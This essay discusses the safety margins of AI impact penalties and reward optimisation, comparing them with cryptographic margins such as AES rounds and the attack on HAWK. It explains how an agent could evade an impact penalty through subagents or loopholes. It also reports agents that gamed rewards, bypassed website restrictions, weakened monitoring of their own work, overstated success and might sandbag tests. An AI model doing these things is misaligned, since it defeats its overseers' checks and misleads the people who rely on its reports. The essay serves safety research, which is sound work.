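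In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a general result of this kind for agents that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe and the danger comes from competence. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary objective rearranges the world to suit that objective. They also show that specifying an objective safe enough for a very capable agent would take an impractical amount of information, but that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still gives valuable results.

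An impact penalty that depends only on outcomes becomes part of the objective, so their result should also cover the penalised objective. The result applies less directly to attainable utility preservation (AUP), which compares each action with doing nothing.

#### How wide a margin would be enough?

Most errors will be smaller than in the one-in-a-million example. Suppose that errors in the logarithm of impact follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Among N plans, the largest understatement is then about

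$$s\sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

The formula slightly overstates the average. For 1,000 plans it gives 3.7s, while the true average is about 3.2s. N counts only the catastrophic plans the agent considers, because understating the impact of a harmless plan does no damage.

If s corresponds to a factor of 2, an error of 3.7s means the measure understates an impact by a factor of about 13. The last column of the table applies Turner's criterion to the earlier example, in which reasonable plans had impacts of at most 1 and utilities from 0.4 to 0.7. It shows the minimum impact every catastrophe must have for some setting of R to be guaranteed to work.

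| Catastrophic plans considered | Largest error | Impact understated by a factor of | Smallest catastrophe must have an impact of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7s | 13 | 44 |
| 1 million | 5.3s | 38 | 127 |
| 1 trillion | 7.4s | 173 | 576 |

In the earlier example, catastrophes had an impact of at least 10, which left an ample buffer as long as the measure was accurate. With errors of this size, even 1,000 catastrophic plans would be too many for that buffer. But searching a billion times as many plans requires a gap only 13 times as wide, so a wide enough margin could still work against a much more capable agent.

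The wider gap is hard to get. An engineer who wants more margin adds steel, but when an AI's designer lowers R, the reasonable plans are also penalised more heavily and the ratio between the two impacts stays the same. To change the ratio, the designer needs a better measure or a narrower job for the AI.

Errors may also have a fatter tail than the normal distribution. Suppose the chance that the measure understates an impact by more than a factor of x is 1/x. The worst error among 1,000 plans is then a factor of around 1,000, and among a trillion plans around a trillion. The margin has to grow in proportion to the number of plans searched, which no designer could manage for long. Bridge designers had the same trouble with the tails of load distributions, but they didn't face an optimiser searching for extreme loads.

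All these figures are based on the assumption that each plan's error is independent. Similar plans tend to share errors, so a trillion variations on a few ideas may behave like a few thousand independent plans. That helps the designer, unless the shared error affects every plan of some dangerous kind.

#### A loophole

In the worst case, the measure assigns zero impact to some kind of harm. The penalty is impact divided by R, so the penalty for that harm is zero whatever the value of R.

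Suppose the robot that fetches a box can also send a second machine straight across the room. The second machine breaks the vase, but the plan has an impact of 0 because the measure counts only what the robot does. The plan earns 5 points instead of 8 because setting up the machine takes time.

| R | Robot's choice without the machine | Robot's choice with the machine | Vase, if the machine is available |
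|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Stay put | Send the machine | Broken |
| 1 | Go round the table | Send the machine | Broken |
| 3 | Go round the table | Go round the table | Whole |
| 10 | Go straight across | Go straight across | Broken |

Without the machine, the robot goes round the table and spares the vase for any R between one third and 4, but with the machine it does so only for R between 2 and 4. A designer who saw the vase break at R = 1 would probably tighten the penalty, and the vase would break again. Following Turner's advice to start with a small R would put the robot inside the loophole.

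### The gate in the desert

In Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares this problem with cryptography. In his example, an inventor protects a password with a fortress, a locked room that needs 12 keys, and a mathematical proof that the program only ever answers "Yep" or "Nope". A cryptographer compares this defence to a gate a hundred metres high in the middle of a desert. An intruder will walk round it, and doubling its height doesn't help.

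A program that checks a password guess one character at a time and stops at the first mistake takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly. An attacker who measures these delays can work out the password character by character. If the password consists of 20 lower-case letters, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities to try blindly, but an attacker using the delays needs at most 520 different guesses, each repeated enough times to average out the noise. Doubling the length to 40 letters squares the first number but only doubles the second. The password's length therefore gives an enormous margin against blind guessing but a much smaller one against an attacker who measures the delays.

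Yudkowsky also writes that a bridge engineer needs to find one design that stands up, while a cryptographer needs a design that defeats every attack an opponent can think of. The failure of all the attacks so far is only some evidence that the next will fail. He expects AI designers to be closer to the cryptographer's position, because an agent that searches hard for a high score produces many of the same failures as an intelligent opponent. If the designer blocks one bad plan, the agent moves to the most similar plan that the block doesn't cover, which he calls the "nearest unblocked strategy".

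Extra complexity doesn't reliably help either. The makers of the German Enigma cipher machine added a wheel that sent each letter back through the other wheels. This scrambled the message more, but it also meant the machine never encoded a letter as itself, which greatly helped codebreakers. A designer who keeps patching an impact measure with special terms may likewise create new gaps.

A commenter on the page objects that Yudkowsky runs two assumptions together. The first is the conservative assumption that a maximiser may maximise very well, which the commenter finds "intuitive and pretty defensible". The second is that training an AI to do something impressive may produce a malicious superintelligence with aims of its own, which the commenter considers much more speculative. Later in the discussion, a defender of the page cites evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced humans,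 who care about other things.

I think the commenter is right to separate the two ideas, and the case against impact penalties needs only the modest one. The box robot sends the second machine because 5 is more than 4, not out of ill will towards the vase or its designer. An agent with hidden aims might behave well during testing and exploit a loophole later, which would make the designer's position worse, but the arithmetic above doesn't depend on hidden aims. It does depend on how many plans the agent can compare and how well it predicts their results, so it applies far more strongly to a capable agent than to a robot with three options.

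The commenter also says that some approaches to AI safety would fail for more ordinary reasons, such as making systems 100 times as expensive to run. The commenter would fix those problems before worrying about an ideal opponent. An impact penalty that stops an agent from doing useful work has an ordinary problem like this.

### Agents that build other agents

Armstrong found that the main impact measures have a gap much like the one the box robot's second machine illustrates. His *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explains that a measure such as AUP tracks what the agent itself could do, so the agent might build another agent, which he calls a subagent, and let it act instead.

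He works this out in a gridworld where the agent earns a reward as soon as any robot reaches a blue button. The one auxiliary goal, reaching a red button, stands for an ability the designer wants to limit. The agent receives a penalty when the red button becomes easier for it to reach, and in some versions when it becomes harder.

First, suppose the measure compares each action with doing nothing for that step. An agent that does nothing then incurs no penalty, whatever its subagent does, so it only needs a way to build the subagent without penalty. It programs the subagent to stand still for two turns and then act without restriction. During those two turns, the agent could still walk to the red button as easily as before, so its own abilities haven't changed and the penalty stays at zero.

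Turner and colleagues block this version by simulating several steps of inaction after each choice. The agent does nothing both in the simulation and in reality, so no program can make the subagent behave well in one and badly in the other. The penalty then works much like a comparison with a world in which the agent never acted, and Armstrong has another construction for that.

Suppose the agent starts eight squares from the red button and a reward loses a tenth of its value with each turn of delay. The red button is then worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, to the agent. The short route to the blue button passes within one square of the red one, where the red button is worth 0.9. A penalty on gains in this value would be about 0.47 there, so the agent takes a long detour. If it stays where it is and sends a subagent along the short route, it is still eight squares from the red button and incurs no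 penalty.

This works only if the agent can't control the subagent. If the subagent would obey a shout of "go south", the agent could get the red button pressed in one turn, and the penalty would return. So the agent avoids the penalty by giving up some control, which is a strange result for a measure meant to limit the agent's power. The subagent still can't press the red button without changing the agent's prospects, so a rule against gaining an ability becomes a weaker rule against using it.

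An agent can also lower its penalty without a subagent, by restricting its own future actions, because the measure depends on what the agent could do in future. If it made itself unable to turn while walking, it could walk straight past the red button without a penalty, because it could no longer turn towards the button.

#### How serious is this?

AUP penalises losses of ability as well as gains, so with many auxiliary goals the agent must keep its ability to achieve each one roughly constant while it builds the subagent. That is much harder than the single-button example. Armstrong replies that a human found solutions for the simple cases, and that a more intelligent agent would have many more actions available. It would also only need to get the penalty below that of doing the task in the ordinary way, rather than down to zero.

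A subagent doesn't help the agent escape the relative reachability penalty when the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted. Armstrong concludes that subagents undermine the spirit of AUP much more than that of relative reachability.

The obvious fix is to count the subagent's abilities as the agent's own, but that requires a way to identify subagents. Armstrong points out that the agent could push a boulder down the short route instead, and it's hard to say what a boulder "could have done". A commenter considered dropping the comparison with inaction, but found that this would give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals, since the penalty doesn't distinguish between people and subagents. The commenter suspected that a robust measure would need to include specific facts about the environment, which gives up some of the generality that made impact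 measures attractive.

Turner disagreed in the same discussion, arguing that simple measures already worked in complex environments and that assigning responsibility was a distraction. The SafeLife results support Turner on accidental side effects. But they are weak evidence about subagents, because the agents in that game had little scope to build something that would act for them, whereas an AI agent that can hand a task to another AI agent already has a subagent.

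### Experiments with imperfect rewards

Most of the experimental evidence is about rewards, not impact measures. Developers often can't directly score what they want, so they train a model on a proxy score instead. Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Developers often train a language model by asking people to compare pairs of answers, training a reward model to predict their preferences, and then training the language model to score well on the reward model. In a 2023 experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a fixed model, so they could measure the true reward as well as the reward model's score. As the language model moved away from its starting point, the true reward rose at first, then levelled off or fell.

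Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a developer can usefully push. They measure optimisation by K, the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, which is a standard measure of how much the probabilities of its answers have changed. If M is the number of comparisons that people made and σ is the standard deviation of true reward among answers, the gain is at most roughly

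$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min(K, \ln M)}$$

This has the same form as the formula for the largest error among N plans, because picking the best of many answers and picking the worst-measured of many plans both select from the tail of a distribution. Once K exceeds ln M, the data can't support any further gain, and more optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Collecting more comparisons raises the limit very slowly. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion to double the gain. The formula's shape closely fitted the results of tests with up to 300,000 comparisons.

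Accuracy can start to fall early in training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a language model for legal reasoning and tested it on 84 questions kept out of training. Between steps 15 and 45 of a planned 476, the proxy reward rose while accuracy fell from 50 to 33 per cent. By the end of training, accuracy on a set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points. The model's answers had also grown longer, with more citations and more legal jargon, which made them look more like a lawyer's work.

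*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among sampled answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that other patterns, including steady improvement, are possible under other conditions. A proxy that is wrong by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Harm depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation finds.

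The same distinction applies to impact penalties. Understating every impact threefold has the same effect as setting R three times too large, and a designer could correct it by adjusting R. A measure that is right about most plans and wrong about a few is more dangerous, although its average error is smaller.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers can't locate in advance the point at which further optimisation turns harmful, and they call for a principled limit on how far anyone optimises general-purpose AI. Nuclear engineers would call that point a cliff edge, but they can locate the cliff edge for a flood by measuring the height of the flood wall.

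#### A penalty for straying

Developers who train language models on human feedback commonly use something close to an impact penalty. They reduce the reward in proportion to the KL divergence between the model's current and original behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this protects against errors in the reward depends on the tail of the error distribution.

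If errors in the score are independent of the true value and have a light tail, meaning that extreme errors are very rare, weakening the penalty lets the model achieve more and more true value. If the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, the model can get an arbitrarily high score with almost no penalty, yet achieve no more true value than before.

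For example, suppose that, under the original model, the reward's error exceeds x with probability 1/x². A new model gives answers with an error above 1,000 one time in 100, and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by at least 10, and its KL divergence from the original is about 0.08. If it instead gives answers with an error above a million one time in 100,000, its average score still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.00015. The penalty for the same gain in score therefore shrinks as the exploit becomes rarer and more extreme.

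Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed, which is reassuring for those models. But they add that real errors are probably not independent of true value, and that future reward models may have heavy tails.

#### Heavier penalties on the same rules

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a larger penalty closes a loophole. They built simulations of 32 real sets of regulations as they stood before lawmakers closed known loopholes, and trained a language model to score well under the rules. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but it rediscovered about 61 per cent of the known ones. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring by up to 20 delayed the model's first discovery of a loophole but barely reduced the share it eventually found.

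They also added a new rule each time the model exploited a gap. In longer training runs, some strategies complied with the new wording but still used the same underlying exploit, much as Yudkowsky's idea of the nearest unblocked strategy would lead us to expect.

Heavier penalties did little, which makes sense because a strategy that follows the letter of the rules incurs few penalties to multiply. Liu and colleagues caution that they relied on simulated institutions and an AI judge, and tried only a few defences. Standard training methods were not enough in their setting, but other defences might work.

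#### From rewards to impact

Understating an impact by one unit raises the agent's score exactly as much as overstating utility by 1/R. The arithmetic of over-optimised rewards therefore also applies to impact penalties, as does the general finding that optimising a proxy selects for its errors.

The effect may be smaller for an impact penalty, because the measure can at most miss the whole impact. If the designer also caps utility, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, the runaway scores that Kwa and colleagues describe can't occur. At worst, the agent faces no penalty on some plan, which is still dangerous if that plan is both catastrophic and high in utility.

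A formula for impact might also have different errors from a reward model trained on human preferences. If the formula is exact about what it covers, its errors lie in what it leaves out. I expect fewer small, scattered errors and more loopholes like Armstrong's subagents, which a larger margin doesn't fix. This is a guess, because none of these reward experiments used an impact measure.

Overman and Bayati's automatic adjustment of λ doesn't remove the problem either. λ rises after each violation the system detects. But if every overseer gives a harmful action the same score as the cautious default, the penalty on it is zero for any λ, and if nobody notices the harm, λ drifts down.

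### Evidence from agents in use

Researchers have also seen language-model agents get round limits without an opponent prompting them to. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, study agents that repeatedly revise their own output to improve a score, such as engagement with a tweet, and cause harmful side effects as they do so. When the agent first thought through safety constraints and searched only among safer options, the growth in toxicity fell by 39 per cent for GPT-4. On a second test, the same approach cut the rate of such behaviour by about 15 per cent. The agents still optimised past some of the constraints.

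The developers of the strongest models report similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models took actions on real websites that they should not have taken, or worked around a restriction to finish a task. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than security incidents it had reported in July and September. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

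Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors models during testing. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A review of recent evaluations found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of the company's own test environment, though models did exploit mistakes people had made in configuring it.

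The serious cases seem uncommon in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a language model to judge 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The table shows how often the model found severe cases of two kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Public sessions | The research organisation's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening monitoring or review without permission | 1.9% | 0.0% |
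| Overstating success | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The large difference in rates between the two sets of users suggests that the task and the way people work with an agent matter a great deal. Even so, 1.9 per cent of almost 5,000 public sessions is about 95 sessions in which an agent seriously weakened the checks on its own work. Such checks are part of any designer's margin, because a designer who doesn't see the damage has no reason to lower R.

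Behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to behaviour in use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to a warning, restriction or obstacle in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its behaviour if the description was correct and worsened it if the description was wrong. Evaluations may therefore overstate how often the same models would misbehave in use. This doesn't help much with rare plans, because a model that behaves better on average may still find the one loophole that matters.

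Some harm also comes from ignorance rather than optimisation, and a penalty isn't the only remedy for it. *The Helpful Agent Problem* reports that a penalty on harmful favours also made agents less helpful. The researchers then tried showing agents which of their earlier changes had broken another team's work, and the results suggest that this feedback let the agents keep granting favours in safer ways. An agent that causes harm through ignorance will benefit from better information, but an agent that is exploiting a gap in its score may only use that information to search more effectively.

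None of the agents in these studies of deployment and testing had a general impact penalty. Most worked under specific restrictions, and several found routes that their restrictions didn't cover. A general penalty would apply whichever route an agent took, but it would help only if its impact measure registered the harm. Submitting a false form on a public website hardly changes what the agent itself can do afterwards, so AUP might assign it almost no impact.

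## Can any margin hold against an opponent or a strong optimiser?

Some margins hold up well against intelligent opponents. Cryptographers design ciphers expecting people to search for weak points, and AES, the most widely used cipher, has survived such searches since 2001. A little extra work for its users creates enormously more work for an attacker. Lowering an agent's impact allowance has no such effect, because a loophole that the impact measure misses uses none of the allowance, however small it is. Some researchers would therefore limit how hard the agent searches instead of widening the margin.

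### Key length and spare rounds

A cipher scrambles a message using a secret key, and an attacker can always try every key. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2001, uses keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Ten billion processors that each tested ten billion keys a second would need about 108 billion years to try all the 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the time, so a 256-bit key makes the search 2¹²⁸ times as long, while encrypting a message takes only 40 per cent more work.

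Key length protects a message only if trying keys is the fastest attack. AES repeats a set of operations, called a round, and each repetition hides more of the patterns an attacker could use. Cryptographers test the cipher by attacking versions with fewer rounds. They count any method faster than trying every key as an attack, even if nobody could carry it out. *Revisiting the Transferability of Chosen- to Known-plaintext Attacks* (Sun, List and Zhang, 2026) lists the best attacks for an opponent who can choose messages and have them encrypted under a single unknown key.

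| Key length | Rounds used | Most rounds attacked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 10 | 7 | 1.43 |
| 192 bits | 12 | 9 | 1.33 |
| 256 bits | 14 | 9 | 1.56 |

These ratios resemble safety factors and are close to the 1.5 that aircraft designers use, but they greatly understate the reserve because the attacker's work grows so steeply with each round. According to figures collected in Aumasson's *Too Much Crypto*, attackers need about 93,000 encryptions to break five rounds, 2⁴⁴ to break six and 2⁹⁹ to break seven. Going from five rounds to seven increases the user's work by 40 per cent and multiplies the attacker's by about 7 × 10²⁴.

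In July 2026 Anthropic published a faster attack on seven rounds of AES, which its Claude Mythos Preview model had found. Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, estimate that it takes between 2⁸⁹ and 2⁹¹ encryptions. The attacker would also need 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted under the secret key. Storing them would take more than 100 billion times the hard-drive capacity that Aumasson estimates manufacturers shipped in 2016. Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, found another improvement at about the same time. Neither result threatens the full cipher, where the best attack of this type is only about four times faster than trying every key.

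As with a beam, a cipher's margin depends on how it fails. In 2009 cryptographers found an attack on all 14 rounds of AES-256 that takes about 2⁹⁹·⁵ operations if the attacker can get messages encrypted under four keys related in a particular way. For that attack, the ratio of total rounds to broken rounds is 1. Systems that choose their keys at random don't give an attacker this opportunity, so the attack matters mostly to designers who use AES as a component of something else.

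### How many rounds are enough?

The 2009 attacks on AES alarmed the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. He wrote in *Another New AES Attack*, on his blog Schneier on Security, that if people can break n rounds of a cipher, its designer should use 2n or 3n. He suggested 16, 20 and 28 rounds for the three versions of AES.

Aumasson, who designs ciphers, wants to cut AES to 9, 10 and 11 rounds for its three key sizes, the cipher ChaCha from 20 rounds to 8, and SHA-3, which computes a short fingerprint of a file, from 24 to 10. The last two changes would make those algorithms about two and a half times as fast. Designers sensibly start with many rounds because they don't want anyone to break their entry in a public competition, but once a standard exists, hardly anyone has a reason to argue for fewer. SHA-3's designers went from 18 rounds to 24 after an attack on 18 that no computer could ever run.

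Extra rounds also don't protect against software bugs and badly managed keys, which are how attackers usually get in. *Too Much Crypto explained*, which Aumasson edited from a language model's draft, compares excessive rounds to building every highway bridge to carry a fleet of aircraft carriers.

The paper argues, in part, that an attack needing 2¹⁰⁰ operations would still be harmless. Its January 2020 version calculates that an attacker with the ten billion fast processors described above would need more than 12,000 years for a one-in-a-million chance of success. Those figures give about 12,000 seconds, or three and a half hours. Nobody has such a machine, but the gap between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹²⁸ is a more useful reserve than the paper suggests.

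Aumasson reviewed the proposals in *6 years after too much crypto* (2025) and concluded that all of them had passed the test of time. ChaCha passed narrowly. The best attack on seven rounds took 2¹⁴⁸ operations, down from 2²³⁸, and the best attack on six rounds took 2⁵⁷, down from 2¹²⁷. Both attacks need impossible amounts of data, and nobody has published an attack on eight rounds. Still, anyone who had adopted eight rounds would have had one spare round while the best attack on seven came to need 2⁹⁰ times fewer operations. ChaCha's designer, Daniel J. Bernstein, considers eight rounds too risky.

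Reduced-round attacks give cryptographers a public measure of how close opponents have come to breaking a cipher, which they can follow for years before the margin runs out. Bridge designers rarely had such a measure. Nobody has proved that AES is safe from a much better attack, so confidence in it comes from the long record of motivated people failing to break it. Aumasson also allows for design flaws unrelated to the number of rounds, which reduced-round attacks would not reveal.

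### HAWK

HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Its designers meant it to be safe even against quantum computers. It relied on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly, the public key describes a simple grid after a rotation, and the secret key is the rotation. The designers chose the key sizes based on how much computation the best attacks then known required.

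On 14 May 2026, NIST advanced the signature scheme HAWK to the third round of its competition (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Ten weeks later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that halved HAWK's effective key size. Claude Mythos Preview needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find the attack, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in lattices.

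The model found a hidden symmetry in the grid that makes the rotation much easier to recover. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) gives the amount of computation this takes for the two larger sizes, and Anthropic gives it for the smallest, which the designers had set as a challenge for attackers.

| Version | Cost of best attack before | Cost after | Times cheaper |
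|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | 67 million |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 4 trillion |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | 8 × 10³¹ |

Researchers recovered a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on one server. HAWK-1024 remains far out of reach, so its margin absorbed a flaw that nobody had foreseen, much as the Brooklyn Bridge's cables absorbed the bad wire. Doubling the key size would restore the old level of security but remove the scheme's main attraction, its efficiency. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the day after the announcement, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. A large margin doesn't always hold this well. Anthropic mentions SIKE, another candidate from a NIST competition, which researchers broke completely in an hour on a laptop.

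Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already shown in *HAWK* that anyone who knew such a symmetry could halve the scheme's security. It was not known whether an attacker could find one, and NIST wrote in its report that earlier techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to HAWK's number system. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that the attack used no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied known tools more thoroughly than people had.

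Green expects ciphers like AES to hold up better because their structure is deliberately messy. Signature schemes need a neat mathematical problem with a hidden shortcut for the key's owner, and a neat structure gives an attacker more to exploit. An impact measure is also a neat formula, and none has had anything like the years of hostile public study that HAWK received. That study showed only what a limited number of human experts could find in the time they had. An agent much better at searching than its testers would be in the position Claude was in with HAWK, whatever its motive.

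### Choosing at random from the good plans

If a designer can't deter an agent from exploiting loopholes, another option is to stop it from picking the single highest-scoring plan. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* does this. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market. The agent might cause a crash because nothing in its goal counts against one.

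A quantilizer needs a *base distribution*, a list of possible actions with the probability of each. This might describe what a human trader would do. The designer also chooses a fraction q. The agent then follows these steps:

1. Rank the actions by expected utility.
2. Keep the best ones, down to the point where their base probabilities add up to q.
3. Pick one of those at random, in proportion to its base probability.

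With q = 0.01, the agent picks at random from the best 1 per cent of what the trader might do. At q = 1 it imitates the trader, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser over everything the trader might do. If several actions tie at the cut-off, the agent has to share the remaining probability among them. Turner's definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) does this in proportion to their base probabilities.

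The safety guarantee takes one line to prove. Let P(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. An action that survives the cut has its probability scaled up by 1/q, and any other action drops to zero, so Q(a) is never more than P(a)/q. If c(a) is the cost of an action, and no cost is negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{P(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_P[c]$$

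The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Suppose the trader has 10,000 equally likely plans and one of them causes a crash, which has a cost of 1, so the base distribution's expected cost is 0.0001. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100 times that, or 0.01. It reaches that limit when the crash plan is among the 100 highest-scoring plans, because the agent then picks it one time in 100. A maximiser would pick it every time if it had the highest score.

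The proof doesn't require the designer to know c, so the bound holds even for harms that nobody has listed, which is the aim of an impact penalty. It also holds however badly the agent's utility function misjudges a plan. The bound doesn't get worse as the agent considers more plans, whereas the largest error a maximiser can find grows with the search. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, where you can trust the heap without inspecting any single apple.

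#### What the bound assumes

A quantilizer needs a good base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted one would come from. Human behaviour is the obvious source, but the agent would need a model of it. If the model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to actions that no human would take, and those actions score well, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of the distribution could take one of them 1 time in 100.

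The margin also holds only if an action does the same harm whoever takes it. One person selling shares rarely moves the market, but a thousand copies of an agent that all choose from the same best 1 per cent of trades might sell together and cause a crash.

The bound applies to each decision, so the risk adds up. At a risk of 1 in 100 per decision, an agent that makes 100 independent decisions has a 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. To guarantee a total risk below 1 in 100 over 1,000 decisions with q = 0.01, the base risk per decision would have to be 1 in 10 million. If the agent instead chose a long plan all at once, the factor of 1/q would apply only once, but the designer would need a trusted distribution over whole plans.

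A quantilizer performs worse for the same reason that it is safer. With q = 0.01, it has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of selecting a brilliant plan whose base probability is one in a million. Halving q adds one bit of selection, which lets the agent be twice as selective but also doubles the bound on harm that the designer has to allow for. In cryptography, by contrast, an extra bit of key doubles the attacker's work.

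*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, doubts that making agents optimise less strongly will be worthwhile, because they would plan worse on every task, including harmless ones. It describes a narrower approach, which limits how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. If the reward for each step depends on an overseer's approval and not on later results, the agent has no incentive to set up an exploit over several steps. Farquhar and colleagues found that this prevented multi-step exploits in language-model agents, including one that wrote both code and the tests for it. The overseer must still recognise bad steps, which is hardest when people don't understand the plan.

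### Assuming the worst

An agent can also allow for mistakes in its beliefs about how the world works. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter describe such an agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). It considers many world models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow from any action, and updates their probabilities with experience. The designer sets a level of pessimism, β. The agent takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to at least β, and judges each plan by its lowest expected reward in any of them.

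Suppose the robot that fetches a box has three models. They agree about the trip around the table, but in model C the owner finds the broken vase and takes away a lot of points.

| Plan | Model A (90%) | Model B (9%) | Model C (1%) | Average | Worst of A and B | Worst of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go round the table | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | **6** |
| Go straight across | 8 | 7 | −50 | **7.33** | **7** | −50 |

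An agent that maximises the average breaks the vase. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers only A and B and also breaks it. With β = 0.995, it must also consider C, and it goes round the table. A plan has to look good in every model the agent considers, so an error in one model is no longer enough to make a bad plan attractive.

The guarantee is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will never be the first to cause any given event of a suitably simple kind, with probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. The designer doesn't have to say which events matter. This works because, for each model of the world, the agent also considers a second model that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then gives the lowest possible reward forever. No experience can rule out the second model before the event occurs, so a pessimistic enough agent keeps considering it and avoids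 the event.

This is the closest thing in theory to a margin against the unknown, but it has serious drawbacks. A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a person, to whom it can hand decisions. The agent defers less and less over time and eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, but it isn't guaranteed to do much better. It also avoids good things that have never happened, such as a new cure. If the mentor once breaks a vase, the guarantee no longer covers broken vases. The agent is also a theoretical ideal, because it weighs a vast class of models that must include the truth, which no real computer could do in full.

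### Buffers around development

AI companies also leave a margin before the capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, because they test models only at intervals and a model could cross a threshold between two tests. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed to test models each time their effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown sixfold. It called for early-warning tests that would leave a safety buffer before the threshold.

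Suppose a dangerous ability appears at 600 units of effective compute, and the company tests its models after every sixfold increase. A warning test that triggers at 100 is early enough, since a model at 99 will reach only 594 by the next test. But if better training methods add twice as much effective compute as the company estimated, the next model will be at 1,188, almost twice the level at which the ability appears.

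The buffer must also cover abilities that testers fail to draw out. When Anthropic's researcher first asked Claude to improve on known attacks against AES, its runs ended with messages saying there was nothing easy to find. The researcher replied with a few short prompts offering encouragement but no cryptographic advice, and within days the model had the idea behind the seven-round attack. A tester who had stopped after the first runs would have recorded that the model couldn't do it. Anthropic also says that in about a year, language models went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. A buffer that looks generous at one test may therefore be gone by the next.

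A buffer works best when an ability grows steadily and testers can measure it, because the company then has time to prepare safeguards. It protects much less against an ability that appears suddenly or that nobody tests for, and a model that deliberately did badly in tests could defeat it. It also does nothing to restrain an agent already in use. A model well below every threshold can still find a gap in its impact penalty, as the box robot did when it had only a few plans to choose from.
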